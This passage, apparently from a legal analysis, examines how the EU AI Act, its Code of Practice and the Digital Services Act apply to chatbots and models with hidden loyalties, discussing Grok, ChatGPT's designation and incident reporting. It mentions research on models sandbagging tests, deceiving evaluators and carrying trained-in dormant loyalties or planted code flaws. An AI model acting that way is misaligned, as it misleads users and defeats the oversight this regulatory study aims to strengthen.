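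Tests can also report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor received transcripts without any list of possible hidden behaviours. When the instructions had forbidden the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that an ordinary model had none. Most of the goals it wrongly reported were vague, sounded harmless and could describe almost any model. An authority should therefore treat a positive audit as a reason to inspect the training records, not as proof that somebody planted a loyalty.

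### What "state of the art" evaluation demands

A provider could argue that the state of the art cannot include a reliable test for loyalties, because none exists. The wording of Article 55 supports this argument, since it refers to "standardised protocols and tools" and a research benchmark is not a standardised protocol. Under the Act alone, it would be hard to fault a provider merely for not running tests designed to find loyalties.

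Signatories to the Code have promised more, because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. They must test with methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its evaluators, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its reasoning and relevant training data. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless they searched early and found none qualified, or the shortcut for similar models applies.

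A signatory that only questioned its model through a chat window for two days would not meet the Code's evaluation duty, even if no available method would have found the loyalty, but one that did everything the Code asks and found nothing would meet it, even if a loyalty later came to light. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform in tests, supports judging providers by their methods, not only by the outcome. It warns that auditing exercises like its own give no quantitative guarantees, and reports that humans were still better than automated agents at detection.

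The Code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the evaluations, so a signatory cannot treat a failure to find a hidden loyalty as proof that the model is safe. Because the tests are weak, the signatory has to rely more on preventing anyone from planting one.

Some behaviour is much easier to find. Users discovered Grok 4's searches for Musk's views by reading its reasoning, so open-ended testing on political questions should have revealed the searches before release.

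### Security against insiders

Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the model itself, and the Code extends this to threats from inside the company. The Code's definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, such as disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and senior management.

Signatories must run background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased model weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They must also check training data for signs of tampering, which is the measure most relevant to a hidden loyalty, although it may not catch one. The Code allows signatories to use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

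These measures have a gap, because the drafters were concerned mainly with unauthorised access, release and theft. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. That exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free, but not for tampering, since a hidden loyalty in a weaker model can still mislead its users. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a provider that stopped checking for tampering because of the Code's exemption would be taking a legal risk.

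The measures also work poorly against a provider's owners and senior leaders. An owner who orders a hidden loyalty can direct the staff who run the checks, and might not regard the order as hostile. The Code partly addresses this by calling for signatories to separate risk monitoring from research and product development, and to give oversight to a board committee or another independent body. That helps only if the overseers are independent of the owner in practice.

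### When a discovered loyalty is a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of result:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
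- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to systems, while Article 55 concerns models. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* connects the two by describing incidents caused by the development or use of a model. A model provider must therefore report harm that occurs through a product built on its model.

Finding a hidden loyalty is not in itself a serious incident, because the definition requires a result. Under the Code, a "near miss" is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories must take near misses into account and may have to update their Model Report, but they do not have to file an incident report.

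A loyalty that the provider planned may still count as a reportable incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so the most culpable providers, those who ordered the slanted answers, would seem to have nothing to report. But the same draft also counts it as a malfunction when a system fails to perform as its technical documentation states. A chatbot documented as impartial therefore malfunctions when it favours a party, even if its owner intended this. The draft covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes incident reports under Article 55, so it is persuasive at most.

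The fundamental-rights category is the most likely to cover a slanted chatbot. It does not use the word "serious", but the draft limits it to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A loyalty that made an assistant systematically disadvantage an ethnic minority could also qualify.

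Whether covert political influence is reportable depends on which obligation it infringes. The best candidate is the manipulation ban, since Article 1 of the Act names the protection of Charter rights, "including democracy", among its purposes. If the ban counts, a large-scale breach of it would be reportable. But this reopens the dispute over whether voters suffered significant harm, and a company that denied breaching the ban would also deny having anything to report. The Charter's voting rights cover only European Parliament and municipal elections, so in a national election the argument would have to rely on another right, such as the freedom to receive information.

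False documentation alone should not count as a serious incident. Documentation duties help authorities supervise models, and they protect fundamental rights only indirectly. If every breach of these duties were a serious incident, the narrow reading would have little effect.

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, but the Code does. The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely causal link is enough.

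| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | How a loyalty could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Attackers use planted flaws to destroy equipment at a power station |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Attackers use planted flaws to steal clients' data |
| Death | 10 days | A patient dies after an attack through planted flaws disables hospital software |
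| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | A chatbot breaches the manipulation ban on a large scale |

The Code's cybersecurity deadline goes further than Article 3(49), which does not list a cybersecurity breach as a separate result. The Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make an honest company less reluctant to report.

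### The four cases

In the election case, Article 55 may be easier to enforce than the manipulation ban. If the platform developed one of the most advanced models itself, it knows that its owner ordered the loyalty and must assess the danger to the election. An authority could establish a breach by showing that the platform knew about the order and left it out of the assessment, without proving that any voter changed sides or suffered harm. If the platform licensed the model and put the slant only in the chatbot's instructions, it would not be the model's provider, and Article 55 would not apply to it. The developer would have to consider how customers might misuse its model, but it could hardly foresee one customer's secret order.

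The investor case is much weaker. Steering people towards one company's products does not depend on the most advanced capabilities, and a provider could reasonably conclude that a small bias is not a systemic risk. That conclusion becomes harder to defend if hundreds of millions of people use the assistant to decide where to put their savings, because the Code lists economic security among the risks that signatories should consider. Even then, users' losses would not clearly be a serious incident. The test in the draft guidance is whether damaged property can still serve its purpose, which is easier to apply to a machine than to a bad investment.

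In the software case, the loyalty falls within cyber offence, and the link to capabilities is clear. If the foreign state planted it through an infiltrator, the provider's compliance would depend on how it had tested the model and protected its training. If a customer found a flaw before anyone exploited it, that would be a near miss. If attackers used the flaw to cause one of the listed results, the provider would have to report the incident. It might not realise its model was involved until long after the attack, since a planted flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

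The company in the dormant case can comply with Article 55 without finding the loyalty if its tests and security were adequate. Once it discovers the loyalty, it has to work out what would activate it and what the model would then do. The company could keep selling a model that would praise a football club while it prepared a correction, but it might have to withdraw one that would push people into ruinous investments.

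The discovery would not be a serious incident, because the loyalty has never affected an answer. If the company had signed the Code, it would have to update its Model Report if the loyalty undermined its earlier safety assessment, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If it had not signed, Article 55 would not expressly require it to tell the AI Office about the loyalty.

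## Risk duties of large platforms with built-in chatbots

Article 55 of the AI Act does not apply to a platform that licenses an ordinary model and slants it through the chatbot's instructions, because the platform did not develop the model. The DSA can still apply, because its risk duties fall on the company that runs a designated platform or search engine and cover the whole service, whether the slant comes from training or from a system prompt. These duties cover a chatbot only if it is part of a designated service, and many chatbots are not.

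### Which chatbots the DSA covers

The DSA has no category for chatbots. It regulates online platforms, which publish what their users post, and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to a chatbot if the European Commission has designated the chatbot itself or the service it operates in.

X has used Grok, the best-known built-in chatbot, since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). Article 34(1) of the DSA covers risks that stem from a designated service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The legal scholar Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Her conclusion is easier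 to dispute for the separate Grok app, which people can use without visiting X, than for the Grok that answers people on the platform.

The same reasoning should cover Meta's built-in assistant on Facebook and Instagram, but WhatsApp is less straightforward. Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7* reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its Channels feature had reached 45 million EU users. Channels are for broadcasting posts to followers, while the assistant appears among users' private chats, so Meta could argue that it lies outside the designated part of the service. The AI answers at the top of Google's results raise less doubt because they are part of a designated search engine.

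On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated a stand-alone assistant for the first time. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Under Article 3(j) of the DSA, a search engine lets users run queries across, in principle, the whole web, and the results may come in any format. OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The Commission published this figure without endorsing the method used to calculate it, and has not yet published the decision.

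OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In early December 2026 it was therefore not yet required to have completed a DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT.

Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" of the search engine. Even if it does not, they think the risk assessment should consider how the model's training and ranking of output affect the information that users receive. A hidden loyalty in the model would probably affect both chat and search, so OpenAI could not properly assess search while ignoring it. If the loyalty appeared only in chats without a search, the Commission would need the related-system argument.

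The European Commission's list, as updated on 6 November 2026, includes no other stand-alone assistant. An assistant that never searched the web would be hard to designate, because it would neither publish users' posts nor act as a search engine.

| Chatbot | Designated service and its declared monthly EU users | What a company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | X, 115.1 million | Whether Grok belongs in X's risk assessment |
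| Meta's assistant on Facebook and Instagram | 259 million each | Whether the assistant is a related system |
| Meta's assistant in WhatsApp | WhatsApp, 51.7 million | Whether a designation based on Channels extends to private chats |
| AI answers in Google Search | Google Search, 364 million | Little |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT, 159.1 million | Whether chats without a web search are covered |
| Other stand-alone assistants | None | The duties do not apply |

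### What a platform has to assess

Article 34(1) requires the provider of a designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU, whether they stem from the service's design or functioning or from how people use it. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA does not tie systemic risk to advanced capabilities, so the same test applies to a loyalty in a small, outdated model as to one in the newest model.

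The article lists four kinds of risk, which CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, summarises in its analysis of Grok:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on the exercise of fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

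The third kind of risk fits the election case directly. The second also applies, since Article 34 lists freedom of expression and information, media pluralism, non-discrimination and consumer protection among the rights to consider. This holds even if the EU Charter binds public authorities and not private firms, because Article 34 concerns how the service affects people's exercise of their rights, not whether the company has violated the Charter. The first kind is less useful because a slanted answer about a party's tax plans is usually lawful.

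For fundamental rights and elections, the article covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so the platform must consider harm that has not happened yet. The platform then weighs how severe and probable each risk is. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people an effect could reach and how hard it would be to reverse.

X's August 2025 report shows how a platform does this in practice (X, 2025). X rated the probability of harm to elections partly by counting the posts it had acted on after user reports, and the scale of that harm partly by the share of reports that concerned elections. It rated the harm as possibly remediable because it could label misleading posts or attach Community Notes, which are corrections that users write. These measures work poorly for a chatbot with a hidden loyalty. Users do not report a slant they have not noticed, and nobody can attach a note to an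 answer that only one person sees. A platform that relied on these measures could conclude in good faith that the risk was small while the chatbot was influencing millions of people.

Article 34(2) requires the platform to take into account factors including recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices. A chatbot is an algorithmic system, and its standing instructions are part of its design.

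### Whether an owner can manipulate the company's own service

Large platforms must also analyse whether "intentional manipulation of their service" influences the risks. The context suggests that the legislators were thinking of manipulation by outsiders, although the phrase itself seems to fit a hidden loyalty well. Article 34(2) then mentions inauthentic use and automated exploitation, and Recital 84 gives fake accounts and bots as examples. The Commission's 2024 proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election also concerned manipulation by outsiders.

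X reads its duty the same way. In its 2025 report, X attributes risks to elections to false information, voter intimidation, hateful groups, government requests and surveillance, foreign interference and inauthentic behaviour. It acknowledges that recommendations can "unintentionally elevate specific sources", but its account of election risks does not cover the possibility that somebody at the company might do this on purpose.

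The wording could be read more broadly, since it does not say who the manipulator must be and introduces its examples with "including". The provider is a company, legally separate from its owner and staff, so an employee who secretly changes its chatbot manipulates the company's service as much as a hacker would. An owner's order fits the wording less easily, because once staff have carried it out, it is the company's own decision about how its service works.

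This matters little in the election case, because a slant that the company has chosen is part of the "design or functioning" of its service. The Commission already applies those words to harm that a platform's own choices cause without any outsider. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommender system draws users into long sequences of videos about sadness or body image. It would be strange if a company had to assess harm that it caused carelessly but could ignore harm that it intended.

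The choice between the two readings matters more when the company does not know about the loyalty. If manipulation includes sabotage by insiders, a risk assessment that considers only bots and foreign campaigns is incomplete. On the narrower reading, the company could more easily excuse overlooking a rogue employee, but would still have to show that it had looked for risks diligently.

### Assessing a feature before launch

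A platform must assess the risks at least once a year, and also before it deploys "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact on them. A chatbot that answers political questions for tens of millions of people should easily qualify. X said in 2025 that it followed a process for assessing products before release, in line with this duty.

It is less clear whether a change to an existing chatbot requires a risk assessment beforehand, for example when a platform's owner orders a new system prompt that favours one party. The better reading is that it can, because the duty in Article 34 depends on how much a deployment affects the risks. Making a neutral assistant promote one party shortly before an election affects them more than most new features do. But Article 34 refers to "functionalities", so the company could reasonably argue that the chatbot's functionality is the same and only its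 settings have changed. If that argument prevailed, the company would only have to cover the slant in its next annual assessment, which might come after the vote.

### Mitigation and the yearly audit

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that a platform has identified, such as changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithmic systems, and strengthening internal supervision. People can reasonably disagree about how much testing is proportionate for a risk the company did not intend. But if the company's own order created the risk, the obvious measure is to withdraw the order, which the company could hardly call too burdensome.

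A platform might prefer to keep the slant and disclose it in a notice. The loyalty would no longer be hidden, but it is doubtful that the notice would be effective. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling the sponsored titles did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose one.

The useful measures against a loyalty that management does not know about are controls on who can change prompts and training data, and tests that compare the chatbot's answers about rival parties or companies. Both need staff, and Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

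Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the platform's compliance at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

Auditors do sometimes reject a company's reasoning. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had openly refused to introduce site-wide age verification, so the auditor only had to judge a known policy.

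An auditor would first have to discover a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty is in the system prompt, the auditor can ask to read every version of it. If somebody trained it into the model, the auditor would need specialised tests, and *AuditBench* showed that these often miss planted behaviours.

Outside researchers may have a better chance of detecting a broad loyalty, which shows in the pattern across many answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that designation gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks, and other researchers a right to publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch is already using the first right to investigate whether Google's AI answers reduce visits to news sites. The second right does not cover private conversations, so researchers without approval would have to question the chatbot themselves, as Finke and Casper did.

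### The proceedings against X

Only one of the Commission's DSA cases directly concerns a built-in chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok let X users alter photographs of real people, and some used it to remove children's clothing in the images. Vergnolle reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that then spread on X.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a new formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These risks include the spread of illegal content such as manipulated sexual images, effects relating to gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also investigating whether X carried out a special risk assessment of Grok's functions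 before deploying them and sent the Commission the report.

On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation it had opened in December 2023 into X's recommender systems, which select the posts that each user sees. X had just announced a switch to a recommender based on Grok. The extended case covers "all systemic risks" associated with the recommender, including the effects of that switch, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. If the Commission proves its suspicions, X will have infringed Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Article 42 covers reporting.

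The Commission can impose interim measures if X does not change its service significantly, or accept commitments from X that resolve its concerns (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list included neither step in the Grok case, nor any preliminary findings, which are formal objections that a company can answer before a final decision. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the investigation as open.

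In December 2025 X received a €120 million fine for infringements that did not concern Grok, such as the design of its blue checkmarks. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the measures X had proposed to remedy them, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that case.

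The Grok case supports the view that a platform must count the risks of a built-in chatbot among its own, because otherwise the Commission could not ask whether X had assessed Grok. X's practice suggests that it disagrees. Vergnolle found that none of X's first three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, even though, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, X had made it free for all users in December 2024. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere.

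The case is much less informative about hidden loyalties. The Commission has not alleged that Grok secretly favours anyone, and its allegations about the chatbot do not mention elections or civic discourse. Its January 2026 announcement also did not mention Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, which had been public knowledge for six months.

The recommender investigation is the more relevant half, because "all systemic risks" includes risks to elections. If the new recommender covertly promoted posts that suited X's owner, the Commission could examine this without opening another case. According to PPC Land, X published the new feed's algorithm on 20 January, and it uses a model's predictions in place of hand-written features. Any preference the model acquired in training would be in its weights, so nobody could rule one out just by reading the code.

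### Why the DSA may catch the election case more easily than Article 5

To apply the AI Act's manipulation ban, an authority must identify a technique that impairs people's decisions and show that significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission must show that the platform failed to diligently assess a foreseeable risk to an election or to adequately mitigate it. It does not have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed.

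In the hypothetical election with ten million voters, the slant had a 3.6% chance of changing the winner if the polls left the outcome very uncertain. That chance may be too small for Article 5 of the AI Act to apply. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the platform had to estimate it, because it helps determine how serious the risk is. The slant would also affect the electoral process, whoever won, by covertly steering 600,000 undecided voters.

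The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta illustrate this approach. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission criticised Meta for not properly assessing how severe and probable the risk of scam advertisements was on Facebook and Instagram. It separately criticised Meta's measures as weak, although Meta had identified the risk in its annual reports. The Commission based its findings on users' exposure to "a risk of severe financial losses" and did not examine whether an advertisement deceived any particular person. Meta can still contest the findings.

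The Commission must still prove that the loyalty existed, which is difficult if the order was oral and the company denies it. It can require internal records, and Article 34(3) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to retain documents for its investigation of the platform's recommender system. The risk must also be systemic, so a faint slant in a few conversations would probably not qualify.

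A platform's strongest objection is that the DSA requires it to manage risks, not to be neutral. No provision obliges a chatbot to treat all parties equally, and newspapers openly endorse candidates. Article 35 also requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the report warns that excessive moderation can also damage civic discourse. The Commission would therefore have a weak case for ordering balanced answers to every political question. A platform could meet its duty under Article 34 by describing its chatbot's political leaning in its risk assessment and arguing that the leaning is legitimate.

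This objection protects an open loyalty much better than a hidden one. A company can rely on it only if it included the loyalty in its risk assessment, and it must send the full results of that assessment to the Commission. It may remove confidential information from the version it publishes, so users might still not find out. But the Commission would know, and could ask under Article 35 why the company was covertly steering voters when it could stop.

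The practical difficulty is that platforms assess themselves. *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found that the second round of published reports showed no substantive progress in how platforms understand and address risks to civic discourse and elections. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and describes the results as sobering. The Commission opened its TikTok case over the Romanian election in December 2024, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* listed the investigation into election risks as still under way in early 2026. None of the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok since then has concerned elections. Even a strong case against a chatbot with hidden loyalties would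 probably end long after the election it concerned.

### The four cases

The DSA is best suited to the election case. The platform is designated, the chatbot is built into it, and the owner's order makes an effect on the election intended as well as foreseeable. An annual risk assessment that omits the order is incomplete, whether the platform trained the model itself or only changed the prompt. The duties bind the company that provides the platform, so the party that benefits has no obligation under them, and neither does the owner, unless the owner is also the provider.

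The investor case usually falls outside these duties, because the company selling the assistant is probably too small or has no designated service. The duties would apply if the same bias appeared in ChatGPT after its duties begin, or in the AI answers of a large search engine. Article 34 names consumer protection among the rights it covers, and a small bias in product advice could affect very many purchases. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation and must now include its advertising system in its assessment. It would be hard to justify assessing paid placements while ignoring an unpaid preference for an investor's products. The consumer protection argument is weaker when the user is a business choosing a supplier, because a business is not a consumer.

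The software case also falls outside the DSA by default, because companies usually buy coding tools directly. However, many people write code with general assistants, and a foreign state that used a designated assistant to plant weaknesses in their code would create a risk to public security, which Article 34 lists alongside elections. If the state did so through an infiltrator, even a fairly narrow reading of "intentional manipulation" might cover it. The Commission would still have to show that writing code is part of the designated service. For ChatGPT, that depends on whether the chat function is a related system of the search engine. The AI Act's cyber risk duties for the most advanced models fit this case more naturally.

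In the dormant case, the platform does not breach Article 34 merely by failing to find what its employee hid, because the article requires diligence. The platform would have to show that it considered sabotage by insiders and that it controlled changes to the chatbot. It could not easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since in February 2025 xAI blamed an employee's unapproved edit for Grok's refusal to use sources critical of Musk.

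The platform must address a loyalty it discovers if that loyalty poses a systemic risk. A preference for a football club, for example, would not. Articles 34 and 35 set no deadline for telling the Commission about the discovery, so the company could remove the loyalty quietly and first mention it in its next annual assessment.

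## Platform rules on recommendations, advertising and deceptive design

Under the DSA's risk duties, a platform can defend a chatbot's political leaning as long as it has assessed that leaning honestly. The DSA also has more specific rules, which an authority can apply without showing a systemic risk or significant harm. Article 27 requires platforms to explain how they choose what to show people, Article 26 requires them to label advertisements, and Article 25 bans deceptive design.

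The three rules also bind smaller companies. Article 27 applies to all online platforms, not only the very large ones (Verfassungsblog, 2023), although Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises unless the Commission has designated their platforms. All three articles cover providers of online platforms but not search engines, as the law firm Freshfields confirms for Article 27. ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine, therefore appears to fall outside all three. Grok on X and Meta's assistant on Facebook are easier to bring within them.

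### The main parameters of a recommender system

A recommender system is an automated system that a platform uses to suggest specific information to users, or to decide its order or prominence. Article 27 requires the platform to state the system's "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must include the criteria that are "most significant in determining the information suggested", and the reasons for their relative importance.

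Suppose a platform's terms say that it ranks posts by how likely the user is to share them, but it secretly multiplies the score of every post from the owner's political ally by ten. If a user has a 6% chance of sharing a friend's post and a 1% chance of sharing the ally's, the ally's post scores 10 against the friend's 6 and appears first. The author's identity decided the order, and the terms don't mention it. The platform has breached Article 27 of the Digital Services Act even if the ally's post is accurate and lawful.

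With a multiplier of 1.1, the ally's post would score 1.1 and stay below the friend's. Freshfields points out that platforms need not disclose every parameter, so the platform could argue that such a small boost is not a main parameter. That argument is weaker if the boost often decides which posts about an election people see, even if it matters little across the whole feed.

When a trained model ranks posts, as in X's new feed, there may be no multiplier in the code for an investigator to find. Article 27 refers to criteria, not lines of code, so a preference acquired in training should count if it largely determines what people see. In the dormant case, the company's terms would be inaccurate even though it believed them. It could still argue that it had tested the system carefully, found nothing, and explained it as well as anyone could have.

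A platform that favours its owner complies with Article 27 if it discloses the preference in its terms. The rule is easier to apply than the risk duties because a regulator need not decide whether the preference is legitimate.

### Restrictions on users' posts

Platforms also use AI to decide which posts to remove or demote, and a loyal model could be stricter with its principal's critics. Article 14 requires providers to describe their content moderation in their terms, including algorithmic decision-making. They must also apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' freedom of expression. Disclosing biased moderation would therefore not make it lawful. Under Article 17, a platform must generally give the author a clear and specific reason when it restricts a post as illegal or contrary to its terms, and a reason that hid the real motive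 would be false.

Article 14 does not help with slanted answers from a chatbot, because it concerns restrictions on information that users provide.

### When a chatbot's answer counts as a recommendation

The definition of a recommender system includes information suggested "as a result of a search initiated by the recipient", so it can still apply when the user asks a question. If Grok answers a question on X by pointing to particular posts, it is suggesting specific information. Grok 4's answer about Israel and Palestine, which mostly cited Elon Musk's views, would be an example if a user had received it on X. The weight given to Musk's opinions would then be a main parameter of the selection, whether or not anyone at xAI intended it.

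The definition is harder to apply when the chatbot argues in its own words that one party has the better tax plan. Recital 70 describes recommender systems as ranking or "otherwise curating information provided by recipients", which suggests that the legislators had users' posts in mind. The definition itself is not limited to users' posts, and advice to choose a named party or product is a suggestion in the ordinary sense. But if every opinion a chatbot expressed were a recommendation, the platform would have to explain in its terms and conditions what determines nearly everything the chatbot writes.

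A reasonable middle position is that Article 27 covers answers that select from existing items, such as posts, news articles or suppliers. In the election case, that would include the chatbot's choice of news but probably not the arguments it composes. A platform should not avoid the rule by having the chatbot paraphrase posts without linking to them, since the answer still depends on which posts the system selected.

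### The investigations into X's feed

The case of X is the closest precedent for an owner suspected of biasing a system, though the suspicion concerns its feed, not its chatbot. In January 2025, Agence Europe reported suspicions that X was manipulating its algorithms to shape public debate in Europe. About fifty members of the European Parliament had just pressed the Commission to act.

On 17 January the Commission demanded that X provide internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it by 15 February. It also ordered X to preserve documents on future changes until 31 December 2025 or the end of the investigation, whichever came first, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, which outside software uses to get data from the platform. Engadget's *The EU wants to know just how X’s recommendation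 algorithm works* reports that the purpose was "direct fact-finding on content moderation and virality of accounts".

These demands would suit an investigation into a hidden preference, because internal documents can show who ordered a change and why, and the APIs let investigators check whether some accounts' posts spread unusually far. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, and by early December it was not known to have made any finding on the feed. The case concerns X's risk duties, so even a decision against X might not settle what Article 27 requires.

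French prosecutors are treating similar suspicions as a possible crime. Their investigation began in early 2025 after complaints by members of parliament, according to Morales (2026), in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris office with Europol. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists boosting engagement for far-right extremist content among the alleged offences, alongside Grok's sexualised deepfakes.

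Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, which comes before any decision on a trial. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for that step against Musk in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

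The French case could make Musk personally liable, whereas the DSA's duties bind the company that provides the platform. But a criminal court would need proof of an offence, while the company would breach Article 27 just by misdescribing in the platform's terms how its feed works.

### Measurements of political tilt

Researchers using several methods have found a political tilt in X's feed. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compares how often 436 German politicians posted publicly in January, grouped by party, with how often they appeared in the default "For You" feed, where only 20% of posts come from accounts the user follows. The feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. The researchers suggest an innocent explanation, that the algorithm promotes posts that attract engagement and that politicians from the AfD and from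 BSW, the party they place furthest to the left, may receive more likes and reposts.

A later audit compared the For You feed with the "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user follows. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that the For You feed amplified right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and reduced left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. Left-leaning users saw no statistically significant change in left-leaning content (−1.4%), although they should have seen more of it if the algorithm simply gave people more of what they agreed with. The researchers conclude that the results fit a general tilt better than personalisation.

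*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the study most directly relevant to the platform's owner, analyses posts from real users' feeds in February 2023, a few months after Musk bought Twitter (now X). Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning or neutral ones. The researchers doubt that the algorithm favoured these accounts for their politics. They think it more likely that the accounts posted more agitating content or received attention from Musk, since both were linked to greater exposure.

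Some of the tilt may also predate Musk's purchase of Twitter. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites work by Huszár and colleagues, published before the purchase, which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning political content.

The evidence for a tilt is therefore much better than the evidence for a hidden loyalty. If Musk's replies make a post popular and the algorithm rewards popularity, X's feed favours what interests him without any secret rule. If the system gives extra weight to posts he engages with, X must disclose that privilege under Article 27 where it is one of the main criteria. To distinguish the two cases, one can compare posts with the same predicted engagement and see whether those he favours still rank higher. Outsiders generally can't see the predictions, so this test depends on the kind of internal records the Commission demanded.

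### Paid promotion and the investor case

Article 26 requires platforms to mark every advertisement as such, in real time, and to identify the person on whose behalf it is presented and, if different, the person who paid for it. Users must also be able to see the main parameters used to target them. A general notice that a chatbot's answers may include sponsored content would not be enough, because the duty applies to "each specific advertisement". If the chatbot includes a paid message in a longer answer, users must be able to tell which part is paid for.

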